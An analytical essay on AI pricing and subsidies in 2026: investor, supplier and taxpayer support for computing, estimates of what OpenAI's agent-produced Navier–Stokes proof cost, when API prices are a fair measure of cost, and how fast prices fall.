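Changes for individual subscribers have gone in both directions. On 14 September Anthropic raised the standard weekly limits on Claude Code by 25%, but a temporary 50% increase ended the same day. A subscriber whose original allowance was 100 units went from 150 to 125, a cut of about 17% (The AI Downside, *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut*, 2026).

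OpenAI has merged the separate allowances for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex into one. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that OpenAI said users could reach the new limit up to 40% faster. If that means using the allowance at 1.4 times the old rate, a limit worth $14,000 would shrink to $10,000.

But competition led Anthropic and OpenAI to offer subscribers more. Anthropic had planned to remove its best model, Fable 5, from subscriptions, but kept it in the more expensive plans after OpenAI released a rival. In October both companies began giving subscribers on $100, $200 and $500 plans API credits equal to the plan's price, so the subscription is now free for anyone who would have bought those tokens anyway.

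### Did list prices rise in 2026?

The best models became more expensive and the small ones much cheaper. The table compares prices from Willison and from *The Unsustainable Subsidy* by the investor Tunguz (2026), in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Type of model | Spring or early summer | Early December | Change in output price |
| --- | --- | --- | ---: |
| OpenAI, flagship | GPT-5.5: $5 / $30 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | +33% |
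| Anthropic, flagship | Claude Opus 4.7: $5 / $25 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | +60% |
| Google, flagship | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $2 / $12 | Gemini 4 Carbon: $4 / $20 | +67% |
| OpenAI, small | GPT-5.6 Luna: $1 / $6 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 | −92% |
| Anthropic, small | Claude Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 | Claude Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 | −90% |

Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 and scheduled the higher price for 1 December. The December prices for the two small models apply to shorter prompts.

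Prices at the top rose mostly because new models were more capable, while prices for a given level of ability fell. Sol, OpenAI's flagship in June, cost $5 and $30, and a better version cost $2 and $10 by November. Even the newest flagships got cheaper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 had both started at $10 and $50.

Some price increases don't appear in the listed rates. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 5 at its predecessor's standard rate but changed how the model splits text into tokens. Willison found that the same English document came to 1.42 times as many tokens, effectively a 42% price increase for that text.

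Tunguz argued in May that AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. He said all three companies had reached the second stage. But by August, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing cheaper models to keep customers who were switching to Chinese competitors, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

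That price war may have wiped out the margin on some small models. In July OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and said that better software had reduced its serving costs by 20%. If Luna had cost a quarter of its old price to serve before the saving, it cost a fifth of the old price afterward, the same as the new price. OpenAI would have gone from charging four times the serving cost to making nothing on each token. Luna may well have been cheaper to serve than that, but most of the price cut must still have come out of margin, unless OpenAI had made other savings it didn't mention.

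Meta charges $4.25 per million output tokens for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, or 20 cents if the customer lets Meta use their data to improve its products. Because Meta receives data as well as money at the lower price, that price is a poor guide to what the model costs to run.

### Investors

OpenAI's customers paid 38 cents of every dollar the company spent in 2025. Investors and employees who accepted shares as part of their pay covered most of the rest. OpenAI would have needed to charge 2.6 times as much to break even on the same sales. Anthropic would have needed to raise its prices by only about 4% to break even in the first half of 2026.

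API prices already cover the cost of serving, and investors' money went to overheads, including $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, which was 44% of OpenAI's revenue. A mathematician who bought $1,000 of tokens in 2025 therefore did not receive $1,600 of computing at investors' expense.

Investors also expect their money back. If OpenAI and Anthropic become very profitable, later customers will repay investors through prices well above cost. Otherwise, the investors will have covered the losses. Investor funding therefore lowers today's price by an amount nobody can know until much later, and until then investors bear the risk.

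Cloud companies' shareholders bear a similar risk, because those companies own many of the data centres. According to Arize, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations around the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to pay for some of their new data centres from savings, loans or share sales.

*AI's Affordability Crisis* cites a Financial Times forecast of large technology companies' returns on AI investment from 2025 to 2030, which compares revenue with capital spending and ignores running costs. Only Amazon's return is positive, at 7.2%. Microsoft's is −9.2%, Alphabet's −15.7%, Meta's −28.8% and Oracle's −35.6%. These forecasts depend heavily on how fast revenue grows, and data centres built in 2029 will earn most of their income after 2030. If the forecasts are right, though, shareholders of the cloud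 companies will have paid for part of the computing that AI companies rent.

### Suppliers

A chip maker or cloud company can invest in an AI company that buys from it. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft announced that they would invest up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales.

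If a computing supplier invests in an AI company but still charges it the normal rate, the investment doesn't make an answer any cheaper. The supplier is another investor, with more risk than most, because if the AI company fails, the supplier loses both the value of its shares and its future sales to the company.

The deal does lower the cash price of computing if the supplier charges less than the normal rate in exchange for shares. Suppose a cloud company sells $1 billion of computing for $800 million in cash and $200 million in shares. An hourly cost calculated from the cash payments alone would be 20% too low. US accounting rules generally require the AI company to record the shares as an expense too, but if the company is private, its shares have no market price to check the recorded value against.

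A supplier can also hide a discount by overpaying for shares in an AI company. If it pays $1 billion for shares worth $800 million and the AI company spends the money on the supplier's computing, the accounts show $1 billion of computing at the full rate, and the $200 million of support doesn't appear in the price.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI a discount in the form of AMD shares. Under a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million shares for one cent each, in stages, as it installs six gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion, about half of the $180 billion that six gigawatts of computing hardware would cost at Epoch AI's rate of $30 million per megawatt. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost of the discount, which would be far smaller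 if AMD's share price stayed well below $600.

A discount on computing matters more for a company's total costs than for the cost of one answer. Suppose Anthropic's suppliers charged it 20% less than the normal rate. Without the discount, serving costs in the first half of 2026 would have been about 19 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 15. Research computing would also have cost more, and total costs would have been $1.18 per dollar of revenue instead of $1.04. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its contracts to show whether it gets such a discount.

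Nvidia may also be charging less than it could. The blog bayesiansapien (2026), summarising a SemiAnalysis article, reports that the rack after the GB300 costs only about 2% more per watt, although it does much more work per watt. SemiAnalysis attributes this to Nvidia's wish to avoid attention from competition regulators and to keep its customers growing. This evidence is second-hand, and the low price isn't a subsidy in the sense of someone else bearing a cost, since Nvidia still sells at a profit. A higher price would also add little to the cost of a query. If Nvidia charged 20% more for its GPUs, the $2.80 hourly cost of a GB300 would rise by 25 cents, or 9%. With serving costs at 15% to 25% of list price, that increase is 1% to 2% of what an API customer pays.

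### Taxpayers

Companies that build data centres normally pay sales tax on servers and other equipment. Hong (2026) reports in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* that many states waive this tax to attract construction, and that 36 of the 50 offer some kind of tax incentive for data centres.

| State | Period | Tax forgone per year | State tax recovered per dollar forgone |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
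| Virginia | Average, fiscal years 2021 to 2025 | $811.5 million | 22 cents |
| Texas | 2026 | At least $1.3 billion | |
| Georgia | Fiscal year 2025 | $474.2 million | 9 cents |

The Virginia figures come from JLARC, the legislature's auditors, as reported in *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (Potomac Local News, 2026). The exemption has since grown to $1.9 billion a year, according to Cardinal News (2026). The Texas tax break cost $30 million a year or less until 2022. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the state now expects to lose $3.2 billion over the next two years. Three years earlier, it had projected a loss of about $180 million for a two-year budget.

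Supporters argue that the jobs and income the exemptions create justify their cost. An opinion column in Cardinal News cites earlier JLARC figures, in which every $1 million of exemptions produced 84 jobs, $10.0 million of economic output and $6.1 million of personal income, more than any other kind of incentive in Virginia except grants. In those figures, the state also recovered 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar of exemptions, more than twice JLARC's latest estimate.

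The Georgia figures are much less favourable. Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), published by the state's audit department, credits the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs running data centres. That is about 21 jobs per $1 million of lost revenue, a quarter of the Virginia figure, and most of them end when the building is finished. The extra activity added about $1.26 billion to the economy, well over the $474.2 million in lost revenue, but most of that value went to workers and businesses. The state recovered only $41.5 million in taxes.

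The argument depends on how many data centres would have come without the exemption. University of Georgia researchers estimated in their evaluation that 70% would have. For those projects, the state gave up revenue and got nothing in return. According to the Cardinal News column, the only sure test would be to end the exemption and see whether companies leave, which is risky for a state that depends on them. When an exemption does attract companies, some of the jobs come at the expense of other states, so the country gains fewer jobs than the state counts.

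The JLARC estimate of 22 cents leaves out local property taxes, which reduce the public loss. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, expects $1.3 billion in tax from them this year. If the exemption attracted only 30% of those data centres, as in Georgia, it brought in about $390 million of that. If it attracted all of them, the county's revenue would offset two thirds of the $1.9 billion that the state forgoes, but the county would keep that revenue while the state bore most of the loss.

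Counties sometimes reduce property taxes as well. The Georgia evaluation describes a typical three-building complex, worth more than $2 billion, with a yearly property-tax bill of $33.6 million. The local authorities would waive $5.9 million of it.

The federal government helps mainly by collecting tax later. A company deducts the price of its equipment from its taxable profit, usually over several years. Since 2025, US law has again let companies deduct the full price of equipment such as servers in the first year. On a $50,000 machine, the deduction saves $10,500 in tax at the 21% corporate rate either way. At a 10% return, getting the whole saving at the end of the first year is worth roughly $1,600 more today than spreading it evenly over five years, or 3% of the machine's price. This mainly helps profitable cloud companies, because a company without taxable profit has nothing to deduct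 from yet.

For the GB300 that costs $2.80 an hour, the three tax breaks are worth roughly this much:

| Tax break | Basis | Saving per hour | Share of hourly cost |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Sales-tax exemption | A 6% tax on $69,400 of equipment | 11 cents | 4% |
| Property-tax reduction | The Georgia example, for $100,000 of equipment and building | 3 cents | 1% |
| Faster federal deduction | First year instead of five years, on the same $69,400 | 6 cents | 2% |

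Together they save about 20 cents an hour, or 7%. That is at most 2% of a token's list price, and the customer gets that saving only if the provider passes it on.

Several states are reconsidering their data-centre incentives. Harpel (2026), a consultant on business incentives, lists Ohio, Arizona and Illinois as states that have suspended their incentives or imposed a moratorium, and Pennsylvania and Utah as states that are adding conditions. In June, Virginia approved the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use but kept its sales-tax exemption (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Ending an exemption would barely change the price of a query, but it could change where companies build. A 6% sales tax on a $5 billion server order is $300 million, which a company could avoid by building in a state that still has an exemption.

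## What did the Navier–Stokes proof cost?

OpenAI paid for the Navier–Stokes proof, so there is no customer's bill, and outsiders have to estimate the cost from what the company disclosed. Their estimates can range from about $100,000 to billions of dollars, depending on how they define the cost and what they assume.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

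OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, so they had the model work on all six still open and on a few other hard questions. The model ran as groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, and the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once.

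The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents had written about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems together. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

OpenAI's announcement gave no dollar figure, but its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. Neither article explains whether this is what a customer would have paid or what the chips cost to run. OpenAI may have based these estimates on API prices, as it did in August when it stated the cost of its ten earlier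 solutions.

### The bill at Astra's prices

At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million and the 300 billion would cost $15 million. The $6.5 million is about 1,600 times what OpenAI's ten earlier solutions would have cost in total at the same rates. The $15 million is a better guide to the cost of getting a result like this, because it includes the problems on which the agents failed.

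The Euler result was much cheaper. If 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. At that pace, 100 agents would write about 740 million tokens in 50 hours, which would cost $37,000. The true figure may be twice that, because OpenAI probably had fewer agents on Navier–Stokes in the first days, in which case each agent must have written faster than 41 tokens a second. OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution as a starting point, so part of the cost of the Euler result belongs to the Navier–Stokes proof.

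These bills leave out input tokens, because OpenAI did not publish how many there were. The agents read web pages, the results of their code, other agents' messages and their own earlier work, and a customer would have paid for all of it. Another large bill suggests how much agents read. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days with about 100 coding agents, or $2.16 per million tokens. His main model was GPT-5.5, whose output cost $30 per million. Even if all the input came from cache at 50 cents per million, output was at most about 6% of the tokens, so the agents read at least 17 tokens for each one they wrote.

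If the Navier–Stokes agents also read 17 tokens for each one they wrote, and 90% of that input came from cache, the input would cost $4.2 million and the total would be $10.7 million. At the ratio SemiAnalysis found for coding agents, about 300 to one, the input would cost $74 million. At one to one, it would cost $250,000.

A low ratio of reading to writing seems more likely for mathematics. The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, or one for every 48,000 tokens (about 36,000 words) they wrote. This suggests that they reasoned at length and read relatively little of each other's ideas. But they may have reread a great deal of their own earlier text, and OpenAI hasn't said how often they did.

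Long prompts could also have raised the cost. OpenAI charges 1.5 times the usual output price for Astra when a request has more than 272,000 tokens of input. If every request had exceeded that length, the output would have cost $9.75 million.

Astra is also only a stand-in for the model that found the proof. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that the internal model solved up to about 48% of a selected set of open mathematical problems, nearly three times Astra's best result. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, a buyer with such problems could pay almost $150 per million tokens for the internal model and solve as many per dollar as with Astra at $50. At $150, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $19.5 million. OpenAI may charge much less for a model of that quality, since its newer GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 per million output tokens in early December. At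 that price, the bill would be $5.2 million.

An ordinary customer couldn't have bought the work on all the problems at list price in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work averaged about 25 million output tokens a minute, but the work on all the problems averaged 57 million, and OpenAI limits its highest regular tier to 40 million Astra tokens a minute. A customer would have needed a special agreement with OpenAI, perhaps at a different price.

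The Lean version added to the cost. A commenter on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated it at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source. That is possible but probably assumes a very large effort. If 10,000 agents had each written 41 tokens a second for 17 hours, the output would have cost about $1.3 million at Astra's price. With 1,000 agents it would have cost about $130,000, and OpenAI hasn't said how many it used. The same commenter cites an estimate that the work would take 132,800 person-hours by hand, which would cost $13 million to $27 million at $100 to $200 an hour.

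### What the chips cost

To write 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, the agents needed about 410,000 tokens a second. Suppose each accelerator generated 100 tokens a second and cost $3 an hour, including electricity:

accelerator-hours = 130,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 3,600) ≈ 361,000

serving cost ≈ 361,000 × $3 ≈ $1.1 million

That is about 4,100 accelerators running for 88 hours, or about 0.2% of the chip-hours that OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4.5. The cost is close to the $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim. The serving cost for all the problems together would be about $2.5 million.

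The speed of 100 tokens a second is a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

| Tokens per second per accelerator | Accelerators needed for 88 hours | Cost per million tokens | Navier–Stokes | All problems |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1,000 | 410 | $0.83 | $110,000 | $250,000 |
| 100 | 4,100 | $8.33 | $1.1 million | $2.5 million |
| 10 | 41,000 | $83.33 | $10.8 million | $25 million |

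The fast case is realistic for a model like DeepSeek's, which averaged about 1,850 output tokens a second per GPU. The middle case fits what outsiders know about the leading American companies. If serving costs 15% to 25% of list price, as Anthropic's accounts and SemiAnalysis' estimate suggest, serving 130 billion tokens at Astra's list price would cost the company $1.0 million to $1.6 million.

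In the slow case, a million tokens would cost more to generate than Astra's customers pay for them. That could be true only if the internal model were far larger than Astra or ran on badly tuned software. Poor tuning is quite possible because the model had been in training for only four days when the work began. In tests that SemiAnalysis reported, software changes alone raised one chip's output about 14-fold.

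Bubeck's estimate may also be evidence that the chips ran more slowly. If "several million dollars" means at least $3 million and refers to the cost of running the chips for Navier–Stokes, then at $3 an hour each accelerator generated at most 36 tokens a second, and the $1.1 million is too low by a factor of about three. If Bubeck was using API prices or counting all the problems, the estimate is little evidence of the chips' speed.

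Electricity is a small part of the $1.1 million. At 100 tokens a second, a GB300 uses about 6 kWh per million tokens, so the proof used about 780,000 kWh. At 8 cents per kWh, that electricity cost $62,000. Generating it on the average American grid emits about 266 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would do about $51,000 of damage by the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate.

If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, the extra cost to OpenAI was little more than the $62,000 of electricity. If OpenAI could have sublet them at the short-term price of about $10 an hour, it gave up $3.6 million. If it turned away customers who would have bought the same number of Astra tokens at list price, it gave up $6.5 million in sales. OpenAI started the work on short notice, so it must have had spare chips or taken them from something else, probably research.

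### Adding a share of the model's cost

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model cost to create, so this estimate of the full cost uses Sevilla and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5 instead: about $5 billion for research and development, $6 billion in revenue and $4 billion for inference. Suppose the internal model cost $5 billion to create and later does as much business as GPT-5 did.

The proof cost $1.1 million if none of the $5 billion is charged to it. Excluding the $5 billion makes sense because OpenAI began training the model four days before it heard the rumour, and would have spent that money even without the proof.

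Dividing the $5 billion cost of creating the model in proportion to chip time gives a somewhat higher cost for the proof. The proof's $1.1 million is 0.027% of the $4 billion of inference, so its share is about $1.4 million and the total is $2.4 million. Dividing in proportion to revenue gives a larger share, because the token bill of $6.5 million is 0.11% of the $6 billion in revenue. The proof's share is then $5.4 million, and the total is $6.5 million, which equals the token bill by coincidence.

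Both calculations assume that OpenAI will release the model. If it had scrapped the model right after the 300 billion tokens, the Navier–Stokes work would account for 43% of all the tokens the model ever generated. Dividing the cost by tokens would then assign $2.2 billion to the proof.

Under the rule that charges the whole training cost to the first result, the Euler proof would cost $5 billion and the Navier–Stokes proof would carry none of the training cost, because the agents solved the Euler question first. Someone who counts only Millennium problems as results would charge the $5 billion to Navier–Stokes instead.

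The $5 billion figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI was still training the model when the proof arrived, and it switched the agents to a better-trained version partway through, so some of the finished model's cost came too late to help with the proof. On the other hand, Sevilla and colleagues expect the research behind GPT-5 to inform later models such as GPT-6. If that research also helped the internal model, the proof's cost should include a small share of the spending on it.

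### Scaling up the token bill

The quicker method multiplies the price, $6.5 million, by a company's operating cost per dollar of revenue. The result is $6.8 million using Anthropic's ratio for the first half of 2026 (1.04) and $16.9 million using OpenAI's ratio for 2025 (2.60).

These estimates are crude. Anthropic did not make the proof, and its costs are weak evidence of OpenAI's. OpenAI's ratio is from a different year and includes the cost of free users. Both ratios use what customers paid after discounts, while the $6.5 million uses a list price for a different model and leaves out input tokens. The ratios also assume a typical mix of costs, but running an unreleased model on thousands of chips for four days takes hardly any marketing or customer support, which were large parts of both companies' expenses.

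### The estimates together

The table uses 100 tokens a second and $3 an hour wherever the estimate depends on the chips. None of the estimates includes the Lean version.

| Question | Method | Navier–Stokes | All problems |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| What would Astra's customers pay for this much output? | $50 per million tokens | $6.5 million | $15 million |
| What would they pay with input included? | 17 input tokens per output token, 90% cached | $10.7 million | $24.7 million |
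| What did it cost to run the chips? | 100 tokens a second, $3 an hour | $1.1 million | $2.5 million |
| What if the chips were ten times faster? | 1,000 tokens a second | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
| What if they were ten times slower? | 10 tokens a second | $10.8 million | $25 million |
| What did OpenAI spend if the chips were idle anyway? | Electricity only | $0.06 million | $0.14 million |
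| What could OpenAI have earned by subletting the chips? | $10 an hour | $3.6 million | $8.3 million |
| What is the full cost if training follows chip time? | $5 billion model, GPT-5's inference | $2.4 million | $5.6 million |
| What is the full cost if training follows revenue? | $5 billion model, GPT-5's revenue | $6.5 million | $15 million |
| What if OpenAI never used the model again? | $5 billion divided by tokens | $2.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
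| What would a company with Anthropic's costs need to charge? | Token bill × 1.04 | $6.8 million | $15.6 million |
| What would a company with OpenAI's 2025 costs need to charge? | Token bill × 2.60 | $16.9 million | $39 million |
| How much climate damage did the power cause? | 6 kWh per million tokens, average grid | $0.05 million | $0.12 million |

Apart from the extreme case of a scrapped model, the largest figure in the Navier–Stokes column is about 340 times the smallest.

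### What no estimate includes

Every estimate counts only the work done after the agents started, but much of the mathematics came earlier. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Their method combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had used it to prove a version of the Euler result, but the combined force on the fluid was not smooth, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth force. OpenAI's agents seem to have achieved the remaining step of keeping the force smooth.

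Two mathematicians working for five years at an assumed $150,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million, more than the central estimate for running the chips. That figure understates the cost of the human contribution because it counts only the people whose approach worked. Mathematicians had been trying since the 1930s, and most of their attempts failed. Leaving out those failures is the same mistake as pricing an AI result from its successful run alone. But the older work also served many other purposes, so there is no good way to decide how much of its cost to assign to this proof.

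The rumour also helped OpenAI. Suppose a company thinks that a $15 million effort has a 5% chance of solving a famous problem. It should expect to pay $300 million per solution and would probably not try. If it then hears that someone else has succeeded and raises its estimate to 50%, the expected cost falls to $30 million. The rumour is free, but it can affect whether the company spends the money. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents to find it.

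The rumour was also wrong. It came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent most of a year solving a version of the Euler problem, which is not a Millennium problem, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

It is disputed whether OpenAI benefited from more than the rumour. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the pair's method, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Bubeck denied that the pair's prompts or proofs played any part, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI said at the time that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models,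 though it thought this unlikely. If it did help, some of the pair's year of work went into the proof, and a token bill would not include that work.

OpenAI's staff also did part of the work. They chose which problems to attack, moved agents between them, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part. Twenty people at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost about $385,000 for a week, a third of the central estimate for running the chips. The tokens that Codex used to collect the ideas may also be missing from the 130 billion, since OpenAI counted only what the agents wrote.

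Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone has written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. For a problem with an official wording, that takes mathematicians far less time than checking the whole proof, but their time still has a cost.

The chips could also have done other work. According to the Miami Herald, people around the world use an average of about 100,000 tokens a month each, so 130 billion tokens equal a month's use by 1.3 million people. The chips could probably have served more people than that, because most of what people use is input, which takes less chip time than output. OpenAI could also have left the agents on the other Millennium problems instead of moving them to Navier–Stokes, and nobody knows what they would have found.

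## When is the API price the right figure to quote?

The $6.5 million token bill for the Navier–Stokes proof is one of a dozen estimates of its cost, which differ by a factor of hundreds. Most people who report the cost of an AI result still quote the token bill, often for good reasons.

### The case for the token bill

The API price is the right figure for someone deciding whether to attempt another problem, because it is what they will pay. The provider has already spent the training money, and one more attempt won't change that amount. Suppose a foundation would pay $12,000 for a proof of some Erdős conjecture, and a solution costs about $10,000 at API prices, including failed attempts, as Adamczewski and Bloom estimated. The project is worth trying because the foundation can expect to come out about $2,000 ahead. If it added 30% for a share of the training cost, its estimate would rise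 to about $13,000 and it would turn the project down.

The price is also public, and anyone can look it up later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models between February 2024 and August 2026, mostly from archived web pages. Two people who multiply the same tokens by the same price get the same bill, but their estimates of the full cost may differ because they have to guess at figures the company keeps private.

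API prices also give different kinds of tokens a common unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, but the prices let Epoch AI combine cached input and output tokens, from small and large models, in one total.

The API price may already cover most of the full cost. Anthropic's revenue covered almost all of its operating costs, including research, in the first half of 2026, so adding a share of the training cost to its prices would count most of that share twice.

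### Where the case breaks down

The sunk-cost argument supports quoting the list price only for a buyer. OpenAI bought nothing when it worked on Navier–Stokes, so for OpenAI the same argument supports quoting the marginal cost. That equals the list price only if the work displaced paying customers.

The share of overheads that a price covers varies by company and year. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs in 2025. Buyers can also pay less than the list price. Zhu points out that caching, batch processing, volume commitments and private agreements with large companies lower the price, and that public information isn't enough to tell by how much.

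An unreleased model has no API price, so anyone estimating its cost has to use another model's rates. The choice of model can change the estimate greatly. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on construction-finance tasks, priced the same 10 million or so tokens at $0.78 to $2.98 using the rates of openly available models, and at about $12, $35 or $57 using the rates of three Claude models. The highest estimate is 73 times the lowest. A company would normally use the rates of its own best model on sale, which narrows the range, but OpenAI still halved the calculated cost of its ten solutions by using Sol's rates instead of Astra's.

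On a flat-rate plan, nobody pays the token bill. When the API price is set to win customers, the bill can fall much faster than the cost of the work, as it did when OpenAI cut Luna's price in July.

The token bill is least useful for judging what a rival company or country would need to repeat a result. A rival that can't buy access to the model would have to develop its own, and GPT-5's research and development cost about $5 billion. Buying the 4,100 accelerators in the central Navier–Stokes estimate, with their share of a data centre, would cost about $410 million more at the GB300's price. Both figures are far higher than the $6.5 million token bill.

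But a rival may not need to build its own model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best openly available models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its combined index of benchmarks. A rival could wait for an open model of similar ability, download it and rent the chips for a few million dollars. The wait would probably be longer than four months, because Epoch AI compares released models and OpenAI's internal model was well ahead of Astra. The cost of repeating the result ranges from millions to billions of dollars, depending mostly on how long the rival is willing to wait.

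### Comparing the machine with a person

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) relays Ryan Greenblatt's argument that a high price for an AI result may still be low compared with the cost of having people do the work. People usually price human work at a salary or an hourly rate, which leaves out the employer's other costs and the schooling the job required. Comparing an AI cost that includes training with a salary alone makes the AI look worse than it is, while comparing an AI cost that excludes training with the full cost of human work makes it look better.

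In an invented example, a mathematician earning $120,000 a year takes a year to prove a theorem. Pension, insurance, office, library and administration cost the university another $65,000. The mathematician's school, university and doctorate cost $600,000, which comes to $15,000 a year over a 40-year career. The full cost for the year is $200,000.

The AI company from the earlier example could prove the same theorem with 10 billion tokens. Serving them costs $40,000, and their share of the company's spending on training, research and staff is $90,000, so the full cost is $130,000.

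| What the comparison counts | AI system | Mathematician | AI cost as a share of human cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Serving cost against salary | $40,000 | $120,000 | 33% |
| Full cost against full cost | $130,000 | $200,000 | 65% |
| Full cost against salary | $130,000 | $120,000 | 108% |
| Serving cost against full cost | $40,000 | $200,000 | 20% |

The AI system is cheaper than the person whether the comparison includes both training and schooling costs or neither. Including only the AI system's training makes the person look cheaper, and including only the person's schooling makes the AI system look five times cheaper.

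A university choosing between the two would compare the API price, $100,000, with the salary plus whatever else it would have to pay to employ someone for another year, which matches neither consistent row. It can ignore the person's schooling and the model's training because that money has already been spent. A government deciding whether to fund doctorates or data centres has to count both, since it hasn't paid for them yet.

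Adding the full $600,000 to the salary also double-counts some of the schooling. Part of a mathematician's salary repays the years of study and the fees they paid, much as part of an API price repays training. Only the schooling that taxpayers or others funded is clearly missing from the salary. However, the $15,000 a year is too low because it leaves out the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. At a 5% return, the schooling would cost about $35,000 a year. An estimate that includes interest on chips should include it on schooling too.

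The cost of a result should include failed attempts, whether a person or a machine produced it. If a mathematician solves a problem like this in one year out of three, the expected salary cost is $360,000 per solution. But the human figure is harder to estimate, because someone who spends a year failing to prove a theorem may also have taught two courses and proved something else.

### How fast a token bill goes out of date

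Four studies measure how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls:

| Study | Period | What it follows | Fall in price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roodman and Bye | About 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks | 13-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running three benchmarks on the best-value models | About 5- to 12-fold a year |
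| Epoch AI | April to December 2025 | Cost of a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | About 3-fold in eight months |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Posted price per token across the models on sale, at constant ability | About 40% a year |

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. They find that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

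*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a less certain estimate. It finds that the price on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, falls 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price rise.

Zhu's rate is much slower partly because it covers the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies suggest, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu also tested whether some benchmark questions had leaked into the models' training data, which would make newer models look better than they are. Leaving out six suspect benchmarks roughly halved the estimated fall under two of three methods.

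Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence against the faster rates of decline, because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months.

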